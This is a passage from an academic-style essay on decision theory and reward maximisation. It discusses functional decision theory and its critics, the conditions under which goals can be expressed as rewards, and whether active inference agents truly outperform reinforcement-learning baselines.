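Gerdes answers only the first two for CDT and EDT. If a miracle changes the choice after the prediction, the prediction no longer has to match it, so two-boxing always does better and CDT wins. If we compare actual agents by what they choose, one-boxers are richer, so EDT wins. He says this is essentially the definition of EDT.

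The other answers depend on the scenario. Suppose a predictor pays one-boxers as usual but imposes a $2,000,000 fine on anyone who decided to one-box by applying EDT. People who one-box out of habit still average $990,000, but people who apply EDT lose an average of $1,010,000. A predictor could also fine agents for what their programmers believed.

Gerdes concludes that there probably isn't a deep fact about which theory is best. He thinks that once the question is precise enough to answer, there is nothing left to debate. He also warns against giving a theory credit for options that nobody has. His example is "Floating Decision Theory", which advises people who fall off the Empire State Building to float to the ground. Floating would be a better outcome than falling, but the advice is bad because nobody can follow it.

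### The case for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, *functional decision theory* (FDT), and claim that it "outperforms" both CDT and EDT. An agent who follows FDT treats her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent in effect runs the same procedure. If the procedure had a different output, the prediction would also be different, so she should one-box. The lesion doesn't model anyone's decisions, so she should smoke.

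In another of their examples, an agent and her psychological twin must separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Followers of CDT reason that defecting always adds $1,000, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Followers of FDT reason that their twin will reach the same conclusion, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

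Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a blackmailer who can cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays her $1,000. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she always threatens an agent who would pay, and has a probability e of mistakenly threatening one who would refuse. An agent who would pay loses $1,000, while one who would refuse loses an expected $1,000,000 × e. Refusing is therefore the better policy if e is below 0.1%.

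Followers of CDT and EDT pay once they receive the threat, because their only choice then is between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. If e is 0.05%, a follower of FDT refuses and loses an average of $500. But if we compare only people who have already received the threat, those who pay are $999,000 better off than those who refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every situation, since a mind reader could always reward people for using a particular theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet and do very well if a predictor pays only them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.

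Defenders of CDT have argued that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the problem is fair because the predictor rewards one-boxers whatever their reasons. But they admit that they can't define fairness formally. For example, suppose a game punishes anyone who acts as a copy of one particular FDT agent would. The outcome depends only on behaviour, but that agent always loses, while agents who use other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares would like a general-purpose metric for comparing theories, but they say they don't yet know what it would mean for a theory to be optimal.

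### Success as an experiment

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends success as the standard and tries to say how to measure it. He compares decision theorists to scientists testing a drug, who have to decide what to vary and what to keep the same.

One experiment on Newcomb's problem varies the act and keeps everything it can't affect the same, including the contents of the boxes. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead. Another experiment varies the decision theory that each agent uses. The prediction varies with the theory, and agents whose theory recommends one-boxing usually get the million. Greene concludes that two people can agree about causation and still disagree about Newcomb's problem because they are running different experiments. In the smoking example, neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion, so both experiments favour smoking.

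Greene prefers to vary the theory. If two agents have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he finds it odd to say that the one who tends to do worse is more rational. A fair test of ideal agents should therefore give them accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. It should also exclude rewards and punishments for using a particular theory, just as we wouldn't conclude that a flu treatment was useless because someone had poisoned all the patients who received it.

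The test also has to begin when the agent could adopt a theory. If the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, no theory he adopts can affect it. Greene says a comparison that still let the prediction vary would measure the success of whatever produced the agent, not of the agent's decision theory. So some versions of Newcomb's problem don't support one-boxing even on Greene's approach. He also suspects that no theory does best in every fair test.

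### Objections to the scoreboard

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* lists several things that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to mean by getting the most utility. Sometimes they compare how well agents who follow each theory do over their lives. At other times, they compare average results when agents face the same problem repeatedly, or results in possible worlds that the agent isn't in.

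MacAskill thinks FDT's proponents are mostly asking which *decision procedure* an agent should use, whereas CDT and EDT are *criteria of rightness*, which say what makes an act right. Similarly, checkmate determines who has won a chess game, but players follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. The best procedure depends on what the world is like, and for people with limited time it probably consists of rules of thumb. He also argues that claiming FDT does better in the standard examples begs the question, because supporters of CDT and EDT can each say that their own choice has the higher expected utility.

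He also describes a case in which he thinks FDT does very badly. An agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would choose the right one. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends the left box, because someone who would choose it will almost certainly find no bomb there.

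Suppose the agent would pay a trillion dollars to avoid burning to death. Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking the left box even if it contains a bomb has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar, while a policy of always taking the right box costs $100. But once she sees the bomb in the left box, she will burn to death if she takes that box and lose only $100 if she takes the right one.

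Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replied to MacAskill that the relevant measure is expected utility calculated from the agent's prior, before she sees what is in the boxes. MacAskill objected that someone who expected, under her prior, to like avocado sandwiches should still choose hummus if she has since learned that she prefers it. Demski answered that choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like is also the best policy according to her prior. His measure is precise, but the basic result applies again, because no rule can beat one that maximises that measure. Someone who thinks the agent should be judged by what she knows now has no reason to accept his measure.

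Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a similar problem about which situations to count. Followers of FDT receive fewer blackmail threats, so selfish agents may do better over their lives if they follow it. But among people who are already being blackmailed, those who follow CDT do better. He prefers to test theories across a wide range of decisions, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but concedes he can't prove that this test is the right one.

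Schwarz also doubts that "fair" is a neutral term. A supporter of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz suggests that agents can get many of FDT's supposed advantages without changing their decision theory. Someone who cares about her twin as much as herself has a reason to cooperate, and someone with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. These are distorted goals like those in the two-firm market, although they wouldn't make a follower of CDT one-box.

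Caspar Oesterheld has argued that there is no agreed metric even for a single problem. He thinks choosing one is probably as hard as choosing a decision theory, because each plausible metric tends to favour a particular theory.

Which decision rule wins a tournament depends on which problems are included. Suppose some rounds are Newcomb problems, in which one-boxers average $979,000 more than two-boxers. In the other rounds, an infallible mind reader gives $1,000,000 to anyone who *would* two-box in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers win the tournament only if more than 50.5% of the rounds are Newcomb problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the mind reader's rounds as unfair, and a supporter of CDT might exclude the Newcomb problems.

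It is also possible that CDT and FDT aren't directly comparable because they define an agent differently. On this view, CDT treats the agent as one physical person, while FDT treats her as a procedure that her psychological twin also carries out. Someone could similarly define an agent by her genes and claim that "genetic decision theory" outperforms CDT when identical twins play the cooperation game. The twins would count as one agent, so they would cooperate and get a million each. But that success would result from the definition, so it would be no reason to accept the definition.

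Experience can count against some of these definitions. If identical twins sometimes choose differently, a person who cooperates because she thinks they always choose alike will sometimes get nothing. Newcomb's problem is harder to settle this way, because both sides can agree that the predictor is right 99% of the time and expect the same payouts, but still disagree about whether to hold the contents of the box fixed when they compare the two choices.

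## Checking that the claim is neither circular nor empty

Suppose a warehouse has robots that maximise the number of deliveries they complete. They complete 100 a day, and 4 parcels arrive broken. An engineer writes a rule that keeps every robot below walking pace. The robots then complete 90 deliveries a day with 1 broken parcel, and she announces that her rule outperforms the maximiser.

Her rule loses 100 to 90 on the number of deliveries. She therefore proposes another criterion, deliveries minus 5 for each broken parcel, on which her rule wins 85 to 80. To judge how much this win means, we can ask where the criterion came from, give the same criterion to the maximiser, and see how far we can change the criterion before the ranking changes.

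### Where the criterion came from

The penalty of 5 might come from the warehouse's accounts. If a broken parcel costs as much as five deliveries earn, the manager had a reason to use this penalty before he heard of the new rule. But the engineer might have tried penalties of 1, 2, 3 and so on until her rule scored higher, which happens at 4. Her win would then show only that her robots break fewer parcels, because any rule that breaks fewer parcels scores higher if the penalty is large enough.

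Choosing the criterion before the trial isn't enough, because an engineer who knows that her robots are slow and careful can still pick one that suits them. Someone who notices an unexpected advantage after the trial may have a good reason to care about it, but she should check it on new data. For example, if she finds in January that the slow robots use less electricity, she can announce electricity use as a criterion for February.

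A useful test is whether someone who had never heard of the rival rule would accept the criterion. A tailor-made criterion, such as a score of 1 for doing exactly what the rival would do, clearly fails. The safest choice is a criterion that the losing method was already meant to satisfy. Lehman and Stanley's goal-based search was meant to reach the end of the maze, so its supporters had little reason to reject that criterion when novelty search got there more often.

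### Giving the maximiser the same criterion

A *retargeted maximiser* is a maximiser given the criterion on which the rival rule was said to win. In the warehouse, it would maximise deliveries minus 5 for each broken parcel. Suppose it finds that most breakages happen on one steep ramp, and slows the robots only there. They complete 96 deliveries and break an average of 1.5 parcels, for a score of 88.5, which beats the engineer's 85. The engineer was right that the old target ignored breakages, but she hasn't given the warehouse a reason to stop maximising.

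A perfect retargeted maximiser can never lose this comparison, because the basic result also applies to the new criterion. Real algorithms can lose it, and when they do, we learn about more than the target. Goal-based search already had the right target in the maze, so retargeting would have changed nothing; the problem was how it searched. The profit maximiser in the two-firm market also had the right target, but its competitor could see how it would decide.

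### Varying the criterion

The penalty of 5 is only an estimate, so the engineer should report what happens at other values.

| Penalty per broken parcel | Original maximiser | Slow everywhere | Slow on the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 89 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 80 | 85 | 88.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 80 | 81 |
| 15 | 40 | 75 | 73.5 |

The engineer's rule overtakes the original maximiser at a penalty of about 3.3. The retargeted maximiser would keep the original policy below 1.6, slow the robots on the ramp between 1.6 and 12, and slow them everywhere above 12, so it ties with her rule in that last range.

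Unless one policy dominates another, some criterion will reverse their ranking, so a reversal counts against a claim only if it happens at a value someone could reasonably defend. If the accounts put the cost of a breakage between 4 and 10 deliveries, the engineer's rule beats the original maximiser across that whole range. If they put it between 2 and 5, she has to say that the winner depends on the exact figure. She should also check whether the result changes when she uses the worst day of the month instead of the average day, or includes the cost of her own time.

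### Which criteria are expected rewards

We can retarget a *reward* maximiser to a new criterion only if that criterion is itself an expected reward, meaning that it gives each history a number and averages those numbers. Many criteria can take this form. To maximise the growth rate in the repeated bet, the gambler can use the logarithm of her final wealth as each history's reward. To account for computing time, a designer can subtract a penalty for it from each run's reward and choose among programs. To maximise the chance of success, the designer can set the reward to 1 for success and 0 for failure.

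The median can't take this form. A 51% chance of 10 has a median of 10, so someone who maximises the median prefers it to a sure 5. Now suppose she gets the option she chose only with probability 0.6, and otherwise gets nothing. Her chance of 10 falls to 30.6%, so the median of that option is 0. Her chance of 5 is 60%, so the median of that option is still 5, and she now prefers it.

No reward function gives both preferences. If we set the reward for nothing at 0, the first preference requires

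0.51 × r(10) > r(5),

and the second requires

0.306 × r(10) < 0.6 × r(5).

Dividing the second line by 0.6 gives 0.51 × r(10) < r(5), which contradicts the first line. Unlike the median, expected reward obeys a condition called *independence*, which means that if you prefer one prospect to another, you still prefer it after mixing both with the same third prospect in the same proportions.

Limits on averages can break it too. Suppose the manager wants as many deliveries as possible, but with an average of no more than 2 broken parcels a day. The original maximiser breaks 4 a day, so the manager prefers the slow rule. But if a power cut stops all work on half the days, the original maximiser averages 50 deliveries and 2 broken parcels, which is within the limit. The slow rule averages only 45 deliveries, so the manager now prefers the original maximiser.

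### One choice or a whole ranking

No reward function gives both of the median maximiser's preferences, but it is easy to find one for each. If the reward is the amount of money, the 51% chance of 10 is worth 5.1 and the sure 5 is worth 5. If the reward is the square root of the amount, the 30.6% chance of 10 is worth 0.97 and the 60% chance of 5 is worth 1.34.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) that any policy that fixes one action for each state maximises some expected reward, because a reward can be tailor-made for it. The statement "this choice maximises some expected reward" is therefore much weaker than "this person's preferences follow an expected reward".

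In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore ask whether a reward function can reproduce a goal's whole ranking of policies. They use this stricter standard because training a robot rarely finds the best possible policy, so the reward function also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. Suppose a reward function puts the right policy first but ranks a policy that makes the robot fall down the stairs above one that makes it slightly slow. A perfect optimiser would still choose the right policy, but a weaker one might choose the policy that makes the robot fall.

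### The reward hypothesis

The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can understand all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives. If it is true, any criterion that expresses a goal has a corresponding reward maximiser. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, comments that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

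Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make this precise. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over finite histories of observations and actions. They prove that a goal can be expressed as a reward exactly when it meets five conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two prospects, the goal either ranks one higher or treats them as equally good.
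- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect doesn't change their order.
- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the beginning of two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed factor γ, which can depend on the step but not on the futures.

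The first four are the standard conditions for expected utility. They are enough if the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened before, because that reward can simply be the increase in utility which the step brings. The last condition makes a simpler reward possible, one that depends only on the latest observation and action. Researchers call this a *Markov* reward. The utility u of a step t followed by a history h is then

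u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

For example, suppose a robot collects coins, and its owner values n coins at the logarithm of n + 1. The first coin adds 0.69 and the tenth adds 0.10, so the reward for picking up a coin depends on how many the robot already has. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, apart from trivial cases, no Markov reward has a total that equals the logarithm of another Markov reward's total in every possible history if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

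The gambler doesn't have this problem, because her wealth multiplies. When she stakes a quarter of it, each head adds log 1.125 to her log wealth, whether she has 1 dollar or 1,000. The robot's owner can solve it by letting the robot observe the number of coins. Bowling and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1, where the goal is a high average total with little variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the criterion subtracts more than 2 for each unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent has to remember the first number to follow it.

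Extra memory doesn't help with every goal. Suppose a hospital robot makes four deliveries a day to two wards, and the hospital wants to maximise the average number that the worse-served ward receives. Two deliveries to each is better than four to either one. But if a delivery is worth a to one ward and b to the other, the even split is worth 2a + 2b, which is halfway between 4a and 4b, so it can never be worth more than both. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them.

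Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". In one building, a designer could penalise a robot for going through a particular door that locks behind it. But other buildings have different doors. Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward reproduces such an instruction in every environment, except when the instruction doesn't actually depend on the environment.

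*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis also excludes goals that leave some outcomes incomparable. For example, a judge might think neither justice nor mercy is better, without thinking they are equally good. Giving each outcome a single number can't represent this view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

These results mean that if a rival wins on the median, we can't retarget an expected-reward maximiser to agree with the median across all choices. But we may be able to build a program that maximises the median directly, and Skalse and Abate note that algorithms already exist for several of the goals they discuss. If the rival loses to such a program, its win on the median shows that expected reward was the wrong kind of target, but not that maximising was a mistake.

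### When nobody can write down the true reward

A defender of the rival can object that the retargeted maximiser may not exist. In the example with three outputs, light training on the proxy gave more true reward than maximising the proxy, and nobody had the true reward to give to a maximiser. Someone choosing between the available systems should choose the lightly trained one, and telling her that an impossible system would do better doesn't help her.

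This is the best reply to the retargeting test, and I think it succeeds in many practical cases.

The rival's defender still has to measure the true reward before anyone can say whether the rival beat the reward maximiser.

Sometimes people can recognise good results but can't afford to judge enough of them for training. Suppose one careful judgment costs $5. Comparing two systems on 200 answers costs $1,000, while training a system on ten million judgments costs $50 million. The win is then real, and the perfectly retargeted maximiser is too expensive to train. A fair opponent is the best maximiser that someone could build with the information and money that the rival's designer had. If the rival's designer knew which answers people normally give, the maximiser's designer should be able to use that knowledge too, perhaps by penalising unusual answers.

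If nobody can judge the results even afterwards, a trial can't show that an agent beat the reward maximiser, but an argument sometimes can. For example, a quantilizer's limit on expected harm holds whichever actions are harmful.

### An audit of active inference

*Active inference* is a theory of behaviour from neuroscience that researchers also use to build artificial agents. An agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce what it observes, and its goals take the form of probabilities for the outcomes it prefers. It chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write as

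risk + ambiguity.

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state, and is zero for an agent that can see the state directly.

Suppose an agent can see the state, and its preferences assign a probability of 75% to finding a Frisbee and 25% to falling into a hole. A plan that is certain to find the Frisbee has a risk of −ln 0.75 = 0.29. A plan that finds it 75% of the time and otherwise ends in the hole has a risk of 0, so the agent chooses that plan. If its preferences are instead 99% and 1%, the certain plan has a risk of 0.01 and the other has a risk of 0.60, so the agent chooses the certain plan.

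Expected free energy is therefore not in general an expected reward. With the 75–25 preferences, a certain Frisbee has a risk of 0.29 and a certain hole has a risk of 1.39, but the mixture has a lower risk than either. The expected reward of the mixture would lie between the rewards of the two certain outcomes.

Supporters of active inference sometimes say that it outperforms reinforcement learning, and sometimes that it subsumes reinforcement learning. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, provide evidence for the first claim from a simulated frozen lake, a three-by-three grid containing a Frisbee and a hole. The agent scores 100 for reaching the Frisbee, and an episode ends when it reaches the Frisbee or the hole, or has made 15 moves. The Frisbee stays in the same place for 500 episodes in one version and swaps places with the hole five times in the other.

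| Agent | Fixed lake | Lake with five swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 | 98.90 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.76 | 64.39 |
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 | 66.08 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.03 | 50.22 |

Q-learning estimates the value of each move by trial and error. The Bayesian agent keeps probabilities for where the reward is and uses Thompson sampling.

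The score is a good criterion because it comes from the task and the reinforcement learning agents were pursuing it too. But Sajid and colleagues also propose another standard, under which an active inference agent succeeds if it learns and maintains consistent behaviour by minimising free energy. Some of their agents, which learned their preferences from experience, fell into the hole repeatedly and came to prefer it, so they succeeded by this standard. A Q-learning agent without rewards also behaved consistently, moving in a circle until its time ran out. It fails only because the standard requires minimising free energy, so using that standard to compare the two kinds of agent would be circular.

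In the retargeting test, the active inference agent's model included both possible layouts, so when it found the hole where the Frisbee had been, it could infer that the two had swapped. The Bayesian agent had no such model and had to unlearn hundreds of earlier observations. A reward maximiser that had the same two-layout model and always headed for the Frisbee's last known position would have an even chance of failing in the first episode and would fail once after each swap. Over 500 episodes it would fail 5.5 times on average and score 98.9, the same as the active inference agent. In the fixed lake, it would score 99.9.

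The large gap in the table is therefore evidence for using a model that includes both layouts, but it gives no reason to prefer expected free energy to reward. The walker's neighbour, who had a forecast, won through a similar advantage in information. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a richer design might perform similarly.

Cullen and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison using the video game *Doom*. Active inference agents did better than agents that were identical except that they lacked the term that rewards gaining information. This is evidence that seeking information can help a limited agent earn more reward, as exploration bonuses sometimes do.

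Changing the environment also changes the result. In the fixed lake, active inference led the Bayesian agent by 0.12 points, well within the margin of error. In a separate experiment with rewards of 100 for the Frisbee and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian agent scored slightly higher, 99.77 to 99.52. When the only reward was −100 for the hole, both agents avoided the Frisbee as well as the hole and scored 0.

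### Does active inference subsume reinforcement learning?

*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) presents expected utility, and with it reinforcement learning, as expected free energy with certain terms removed. Da Costa and colleagues work out when minimising expected free energy also maximises expected reward. They make the preferred probability of a state proportional to exp(β × reward), and let β grow without limit, so that only the most rewarding states matter. If the agent also knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly, the plan with the lowest expected free energy has the highest expected reward. Among plans tied for the highest expected reward, the agent chooses those that keep more options open and lead to clearer observations.

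On expected reward, such an agent can therefore tie with a perfect reward maximiser but can't beat it. The standard version of active inference guarantees a tie only when planning one step ahead, because the agent evaluates fixed sequences of actions. Suppose reading the forecast reduces the reward of the walker with the umbrella by 0.5. Reading it and then taking the umbrella regardless is worth 5.5, reading it and then leaving the umbrella is worth 4.5, and taking the umbrella without reading is worth 6. If she compares only these sequences, she won't read the forecast, although reading it and acting on it is worth 6.5. In a newer version, called sophisticated inference, the agent considers how it will respond to what it sees, which makes it optimal over any finite number of steps.

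With less extreme preferences, the information term can partly make up for this weakness. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that expected free energy approximates the best reward-earning policy by valuing information. Wei also says that the most widely accepted justification for expected free energy is still its intuitive appeal and its resemblance to a quantity from approximate Bayesian inference. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) questions whether minimising expected free energy follows from the *free energy principle*, the theory behind active inference. Anyone who uses expected free energy as the criterion therefore needs a further reason for it.

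Reinforcement learning can also include active inference. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that, for policies that respond to feedback, minimising expected free energy is a problem within modern reinforcement learning theory. A *convex* problem of this kind can score the whole pattern of states that a policy visits, instead of adding up a fixed reward for each state. So which framework includes the other depends on how broadly we define reinforcement learning. Even a framework that includes every reward maximiser as a special case needn't outperform them, since its other settings may do worse.

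Recent evidence on performance is mixed. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that earlier studies often found active inference performed comparably to classical reinforcement learning. *AXIOM* (2025) reports a stronger result for a game-playing system based on active inference. After 10,000 steps, the system had earned at least as much reward as two deep reinforcement learning systems, BBF and DreamerV3, in every game of the Gameworld benchmark. These games are designed to be easy for people to learn within minutes, and they don't require difficult exploration.

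Total reward is a fair criterion, and learning quickly is valuable when experience is hard to collect. But AXIOM also represents the world as separate objects and expands its model as it learns, and its developers attribute much of its performance to this model. Comparing AXIOM with a reward maximiser that uses the same model would show how much expected free energy contributed. It would also help to know whether the ranking changes after 100,000 steps.

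*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) makes the different claim that active inference suits robots in changing conditions because it uses one objective for perception, control and learning. This is an engineering claim, so a fair test might compare how long two teams take to build a working robot, or how often their robots fail. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* instead compares models by how well they fit people's choices. A model could win on that criterion by reproducing people's mistakes, and would then earn less reward than a model that fits their choices badly.

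### A complete claim in one sentence

A claim to beat a reward maximiser is complete if it fills in every part of this sentence:

> In [environments], [rival rule] does better than [maximiser and its reward] on [criterion, including how it summarises uncertain outcomes] when both have [available policies and information] and their use of computing and other resources is counted by [method]. This criterion matters because [reason independent of the rival].

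For the frozen lake, it might read:

In a three-by-three lake where the Frisbee and the hole swap places five times in 500 episodes, an agent that minimises expected free energy has an average score of 98.9, compared with 64.4 for a Thompson sampling agent that maximises reward. Both agents can make the same moves, but only the first has a model of both layouts. The comparison ignores how much computing each agent uses. Average score matters here because the task is to reach the Frisbee.
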